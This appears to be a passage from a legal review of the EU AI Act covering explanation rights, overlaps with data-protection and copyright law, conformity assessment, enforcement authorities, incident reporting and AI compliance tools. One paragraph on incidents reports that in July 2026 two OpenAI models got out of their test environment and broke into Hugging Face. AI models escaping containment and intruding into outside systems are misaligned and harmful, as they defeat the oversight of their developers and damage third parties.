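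She can also ask for an explanation under Article 15. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer is entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may help. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much she may see.

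The ruling largely matches what Sartor and Lagioia wanted in 2020 and gives it a firmer basis. They had proposed a best-effort duty, limited by technical feasibility and cost, while the Court recognised an enforceable right.

If a loan officer actually makes the decision and treats the score as one factor among several, the decision is not solely automated, and the GDPR rights just described may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act covers this case. It applies to decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even when a human makes the final choice. The applicant can ask the bank to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but she does not gain a right to a new one.

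Article 86(3) limits the right to an explanation to cases where EU law does not already provide it. Without that limit, a bank could face two sets of rules for the same explanation, and under Article 2(7) the Act is not meant to alter the GDPR. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, already entitles consumers to an explanation and a human review when a credit check involves automated processing, whether or not a human took the final decision. Article 86 may therefore add little in consumer lending. It would matter more to a sole trader seeking a business loan or to a rejected job applicant.

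Article 86 arguably took effect in August 2026, because it is not one of the high-risk duties in Chapter III. But it depends on a high-risk category whose main rules apply only from December 2027.

### Overlaps with data protection, copyright and platform law

De Gregorio and colleagues find similar coordination problems with general-purpose models. Their data protection example is from March 2023, when the Italian regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there for about four weeks. They take the case as proof of how hard it is to reconcile training on vast datasets with lawful, fair and transparent processing. In his 2020 study, Sartor was more confident that interpretation would be enough, although he warned of trouble if the authorities did not provide guidance.

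On copyright, De Gregorio and colleagues cite *Kneschke v LAION*, which the Hamburg Regional Court decided on 27 September 2024. A photographer sued a non-profit organisation that had copied one of his pictures while building a dataset for AI training, and lost. They read the judgment as allowing the use of protected material only under the exception for non-commercial scientific research. The court did decide the case on that ground, but EU law also has a general exception for text and data mining, which commercial developers can use unless the rightholder has opted out. The AI Act relies on this general exception by requiring model providers to have a copyright policy that respects such opt-outs.

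They also wrongly state that providers of open-source models are exempt from both the documentation duties and the duty to have a copyright policy, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 53(2) lifts only the documentation duties, so a company that releases its model's parameters to everyone must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

The third overlap is with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks such as disinformation. When a search engine builds a language model into its results, both laws can apply to the same false answer. Recital 118 of the AI Act reduces the duplication by presuming that a platform which manages these risks under the Digital Services Act also meets the matching duties for the model. The presumption fails if the model creates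 significant risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover. De Gregorio and colleagues expect uncertainty about when the presumption applies, and expect some duties to apply twice.

### Can a product-safety law protect rights?

The AI Act takes many of its mechanisms from EU product safety law, including technical standards and checks before sale. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) argue that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail because the two legal traditions are structured differently. In another abstract of the article, they call the Act a "medley" that may deliver too little of both. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta compare the Act with the GDPR and argue that moving away from a rights-based approach weakens human rights protection.

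The loan example shows why this objection is serious. Suppose the scoring system passes every required test and judges 97 in 100 applicants correctly. It may be good enough to sell as a product, but the other three applicants still have a right to fair treatment, and the system's average accuracy does not satisfy that right. Boonstra and colleagues describe the Act as requiring that a system's expected benefits outweigh its remaining risks. People have rights partly so that others cannot trade away their interests in this way.

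Sartor's texts contain a partial reply. The Act leaves the GDPR in place, so the EU has not replaced one approach with the other, and the refused applicant can use both laws. According to the 2020 brief, the older approach also has a weakness, because individual rights do little about the social effects of mass processing. Bans and checks before sale can protect people who never learn that a system has judged them. The direct assessment that Ferrigno and colleagues propose would give rights a larger place in the Act's procedures.

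The reply is weakest on remedies. Under the Act, the applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority and sometimes obtain an explanation, but she has to seek compensation under the GDPR or national law. Micklitz and Sartor deliberately leave court actions by companies and civil society groups out of their article. The 2020 study called for collective actions, but only in data protection. So their defence of the Act as a protector of rights depends heavily on the GDPR staying strong. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the GDPR too, partly to make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data.

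## Can the Act be enforced, and would AI help?

Micklitz and Sartor think the Act will be very hard to enforce as it stands. Companies have to work out their duties from several layers of rules, and most of them certify their own systems. The authorities that should check on them are numerous, poorly connected and often short of staff. Micklitz and Sartor want companies and authorities to use AI tools to deal with these difficulties. Events in 2026 mostly support their view of the problem, but there is little evidence so far that the tools would solve the hardest part of it.

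### Rules written outside the Act

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It gives no figure, so the maker of a program that ranks job applicants cannot tell from the Act alone how often the program may be wrong. Micklitz and Sartor describe the further layers of rules that should settle such questions:

| Layer | Who writes it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
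| Requirements in the Act | Parliament and the member states' governments | Binding |
| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary, but following them creates a presumption of compliance |
| Common specifications | The Commission, if standards are late or inadequate | The same presumption; a provider that departs from them must justify its alternative |
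| Guidelines and benchmarks | Mainly the Commission | Not binding |
| Codes and model contract terms | Companies and other interested groups, with the AI Office | Mostly voluntary |

A provider may ignore a harmonised standard, but it then has to prove compliance some other way. Micklitz and Sartor therefore expect the standards to be binding in practice.

This gives industry a large part in deciding what the law requires. De Gregorio and colleagues warn that industrial interests prevail in the drafting of standards and codes, though they note that the Commission tries to offset this with public consultations and oversight. Civil society groups tend to want the Commission to write the rules itself. Micklitz and Sartor doubt that this would serve the public better, because industry has most of the expertise and the Commission's common specifications in other fields were too general to use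 on their own. They see no alternative to sharing the work with industry, but they want other groups to have a real say.

They also doubt that the EU can do much to adapt existing international AI standards to fundamental rights. This is a serious weakness because engineers on a standards committee can agree on how to measure a hiring program's error rate, but they have no special authority to decide how much that rate may differ between men and women.

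The standards are also late. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) held 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025. A small legal technology firm told them it expected the standards only around August 2026, when the high-risk duties were then due to begin. Small companies would have had no time to use the standards and would have needed to pay for legal advice instead. The postponement of those duties to December 2027 eases that problem.

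### Who checks the provider?

Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems carry out their own conformity assessment. The provider checks its system and paperwork against the requirements, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system. The main exception is biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition. Their providers can avoid an outside certifier only if they apply standards or common specifications that cover the requirements.

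The rule is different for AI inside products. If EU law already requires an outside certifier, called a notified body, to approve a product, that certifier must also check the product's AI. Micklitz and Sartor find the result paradoxical. Outside certifiers check the AI in a medical scanner, a kind of product they have known for decades, but hardly ever check a new program that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Yet these stand-alone programs are more likely to cause the psychological, economic and rights-related harms that the Act is meant to prevent.

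In Recital 125, the legislators justify limiting outside certification "at least in an initial phase" on the grounds that certifiers have experience with product safety, while stand-alone systems pose different risks. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend outside certification later by delegated act. Capacity could be an obstacle, though. The head of a health software company told Hacker and colleagues that notified bodies were already overworked and too few in number.

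Outside certification can also fail. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, even though the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system and visited its premises several times, with all visits announced in advance. Micklitz and Sartor point out that the law at the time neither required certifiers to monitor a manufacturer after approval nor expressly allowed them to inspect without notice.

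They fear that the AI Act repeats the mistake. Annex VII requires notified bodies to carry out periodic audits but does not specify whether these audits may be unannounced. They suggest that the Commission give notified bodies the power to make unannounced visits, which public authorities already have.

Their summary of the court case that followed is too broad. They write that the EU Court of Justice held certifiers not liable. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15), decided in 2017, the Court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise inspections but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. It left the conditions of liability to national law.

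With self-certification, no outsider has to check the system before it goes on sale. The provider must monitor its own system afterwards, but Micklitz and Sartor doubt that companies will correct their own faults without a strong motive. Enforcement therefore depends largely on whether the authorities can find the faults that providers miss or hide.

### The authorities

Under its 2021 proposal, the Commission would coordinate national enforcers, advised by a board of national representatives. In 2023 Parliament asked for a more independent AI Office, which might have grown into a European regulator like the one for securities markets. The final Act has an AI Office, but it is part of the Commission. A scientific panel and a forum of interested groups give advice, and the board helps national authorities apply the rules consistently.

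Member states still do most of the enforcement. Each must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors certifiers. Micklitz and Sartor put the total across the 27 member states at 54 designated authorities, "if not many more". Article 70 allows one body to hold both roles, so the number of separate bodies could be lower.

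They also cite the EU's list of market surveillance authorities, which is 322 pages long and includes more than 1,000 entities in 30 fields. The list covers products of all kinds, so it is better evidence of how fragmented product supervision already is than of how many bodies will supervise AI.

General-purpose models are the exception, because the Commission alone supervises their providers. De Gregorio and colleagues think it makes sense to have one strong supervisor for a few global companies, but they expect disputes over who is responsible for what. They also worry that, because each country sets its own penalties, companies might engage in forum shopping, choosing the country with the most lenient enforcement.

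Two features of the Act limit that risk. Article 99 sets common maximum fines, and a national authority can investigate any system on its own market, wherever the provider is based. A company that sells hiring software in Spain cannot escape the Spanish authority by moving to another member state. Countries can still differ greatly in how often they investigate and how much they fine.

National authorities can respond differently even after they agree that a system is dangerous. Suppose the Spanish authority restricts the hiring software. Other authorities and the Commission normally have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If anyone objects, the Commission decides whether the Spanish measure was justified. Each country then chooses its own "appropriate" restriction, so Micklitz and Sartor expect the same risk to lead to different measures across countries.

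### What changed in 2026

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported a few days earlier that the unit that evaluates the models had only 36 staff.

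Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the AI Office shares enforcement of the Act with national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. New transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes also began to apply on August 2.

The Digital Omnibus moved some supervision from the member states to the Commission. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the AI Office supervise AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms. The office would supervise a model developer's own chatbot, while national authorities would supervise a bank that built its own chatbot on the same model. This reduces the number of authorities that deal with the largest companies but does not remove the boundary that worries De Gregorio and colleagues.

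National authorities were slower to get ready. Micklitz and Sartor regret that the legislators did not require each country to designate a single authority, but Article 70(2) does require each to name a single point of contact. The deadline was August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission who theirs was, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that cites a European Parliament briefing.

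The head of research at Empion, a German recruitment technology firm, told Hacker and colleagues that firms which took the Act seriously were at a disadvantage, since they spent heavily on compliance while others ignored the rules because there was no authority to enforce them. Some companies had put off full compliance until supervisors were in place. A medical software firm described being asked in tenders to promise that its product met all present and future legal requirements "that may apply".

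A lawyer from the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights group, predicted that understaffed authorities would create a moratorium in practice anyway. He opposed a formal delay because it would stop the authorities from pursuing even deliberate and serious violations.

These interviews show what kinds of problem exist, but not how common they are, because Hacker and colleagues chose participants for variety. The German AI Association supported the study, and companies have an interest in describing compliance as difficult. The interviews also predate the Omnibus. Still, most of the companies wanted finished standards, short practical guidance and someone to call with questions, not repeal of the Act.

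### Incidents and alerts

A provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. Micklitz and Sartor give the deadlines as two days for infrastructure failures and widespread infringements, "immediately" for deaths, and 15 days for everything else.

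They leave out the time limit for reporting deaths. Under Article 73, as adopted in 2024, the provider must report a death as soon as it establishes or suspects a link to the system, and no later than ten days after learning of the incident. The other deadlines are also maximums. The order of urgency is odd. If an AI system that sorts emergency calls sends an ambulance too late and the patient dies, the provider may have up to ten days to tell the authority, but a provider must report a serious and irreversible failure in the power grid within two days.

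Micklitz and Sartor are more troubled by what happens after the report is made. The authority that receives it must tell the Commission but has no general duty to tell its counterparts in other countries. Notified bodies report refused or withdrawn certificates to the notifying authority, but not to the market surveillance authority that might need to act. The Act also uses "risk", "serious risk" and "serious incident" without explaining how they relate to the same or similar terms in the EU's general law on market surveillance.

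The EU has a rapid alert system for dangerous consumer products, Safety Gate, through which national authorities warn each other and, in part, the public. A faulty toy found in Finland can soon prompt checks in Portugal. Micklitz and Sartor find it amazing that the Act has nothing similar for stand-alone AI systems. Its only alert procedure is for the scientific panel to use, and it covers only general-purpose models.

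The gap is somewhat narrower than they suggest. Under Article 73(11), national authorities must notify the Commission of serious incidents through the rapid information exchange set up by Article 20 of the market surveillance regulation. But this covers only harm that has already happened, so authorities would still lack a dedicated system for sharing early warnings, for example about a hiring program that looks likely to discriminate.

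An incident in July 2026 showed that information can also fail to reach the AI Office. Two OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. If it counted as a serious incident under Article 55, OpenAI should have reported it to the AI Office without undue delay.

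### What AI tools could do

Micklitz and Sartor do not expect the EU to solve these problems by centralising enforcement, because the treaties leave most of it to the member states. They also find it hard to imagine the Commission taking a government to court for understaffing its AI authority. Shared software could make enforcement more effective and help weaker authorities catch up with stronger ones. They suggest five uses:

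- Testing systems, for example by comparing a hiring program's error rates for men and women.
- Writing and reading documentation. A language model could help a small provider draft its technical file and help an inspector find what is missing from it.
- Handling communication between companies and authorities, and generating explanations of individual decisions.
- Matching facts to legal requirements. A program can apply a clear rule, such as how long a provider must keep logs, and machine learning can flag cases that resemble past violations.
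- Detecting violations that people commit through AI, for example by comparing a model's output with copyrighted works.

Testing is the most convincing of these because it examines the system itself, but it cannot determine what counts as fair. A hiring program that recommends equal shares of men and women may still wrongly reject more of the qualified women, passing one common test of fairness and failing another. Micklitz and Sartor accept that statistics are only proxies for a contested political idea, and that people must decide which measure fits the case.

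Using machine learning to match facts to rules requires a large collection of decided cases, which authorities would have to pool. No such collection can exist yet for the Act's duties on high-risk AI systems.

Documentation tools could help small companies most, but they could also make the authorities' work harder. If a language model can write a convincing technical file in an afternoon, careless providers can get one as easily as careful ones. Micklitz and Sartor also say that authorities should not rely on technology from the companies they regulate. That will be difficult, since several leading language models come from companies the AI Office supervises.

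Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, go further and argue that only automated compliance will be fast enough. A modern AI system may contain dozens of models and change constantly, so a manual assessment can be out of date by the time it is finished. They propose one program that checks the system and another that repairs any violation the first one finds. They consider a false finding of compliance especially harmful, because nobody then repairs the violation. But the checking program needs reliable information, some of which comes from suppliers that the provider has no reason to trust. They acknowledge that verifying such information without direct access to it is still an "open problem".

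### Claudette

The Bologna group's best example of such a tool is Claudette, its detector of unfair clauses in contracts and privacy policies. Legal experts labelled clauses as fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair, and the developers trained the system on those labels. Micklitz and Sartor call it successful but give no accuracy figure. The developers published tests on 50 online contracts in 2019. The best version found about 80% of the clauses the experts had labelled potentially or clearly unfair, and about 80% of its warnings were correct.

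That was useful for a consumer group that could not read thousands of contracts, as long as a lawyer checked the results. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate today's language models. The group has since extracted information from privacy policies by asking such models detailed questions, and Micklitz and Sartor think the same method could work on the documentation of high-risk systems.

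They admit two limits, which better models would not remove. Claudette analyses only text, so it can check whether a privacy policy is lawful but not whether the company follows it. It also works on public documents, whereas the technical documentation of a high-risk system is confidential. An authority can demand that documentation, but a civil society group generally cannot. CompuLaw's aim of letting such groups check AI systems for themselves is therefore much harder to achieve under the AI Act than under consumer law.

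### A test on the Act itself

Galli, Dal Pont and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching the AI Act... with AI*, tested a small part of the programme by asking whether a language model could list the Act's obligations and identify who owes each one to whom. One of the four authors is Galileo Sartor, not Giovanni, though CompuLaw partly funded the work.

The researchers first searched the Act for sentences with words such as "shall" and "must". Many of these sentences create no duty. For instance, "The Board shall be composed of one representative per Member State" sets up an institution. The researchers therefore used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to sort the sentences into duties, prohibitions, definitions and other types. For each duty, the model then identified who must act, what they must do, under what conditions and for whose benefit. The researchers put the results into a searchable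 network of obligations.

Of 729 sentences, the model classified 603 as containing obligations and about 31 as containing prohibitions. The European Commission had the most duties, followed by providers. The exact totals are uncertain because the paper lists 136 duties for the Commission in its abstract and 146 in a table.

Four doctoral students checked 60 randomly chosen sentences, two students to each half, and a fifth expert reviewed them all and settled disagreements. The model sorted 93% of the sentences correctly, according to their judgments. It identified the person or body with the duty more than 99% of the time, but the thing the duty concerned only 89%. With a sample of 60, the true rate for sorting could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 97%. A 7% error rate across the whole Act would mean about 50 misclassified sentences.

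The experts often disagreed about whether the model had sorted a sentence correctly. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was only 0.29. For the model's answers about who had the duty, it was −0.01. Galli and colleagues interpret such negative scores as systematic disagreement, probably mistakenly, because a few stray objections can push alpha to zero when nearly every answer is correct. If two experts judged the same 60 answers and each rejected a different one, they would agree on 58 and still score about −0.01.

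More importantly, nobody measured how many obligations the method missed. The experts saw only sentences that the keyword search had found. Galli and colleagues compared selected provisions with the French and German versions and found no substantial omissions, but a company that relied on the list would need a more thorough check. Missing an obligation could lead to a fine, which is more serious than the time wasted on a wrong entry.

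Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, and even this version could give a compliance officer a useful first draft. But the experiment covered only the text of the Act, which is public and nobody has a reason to falsify. An inspector has to find out whether a provider's confidential documentation is true, and neither this system nor Claudette does that.
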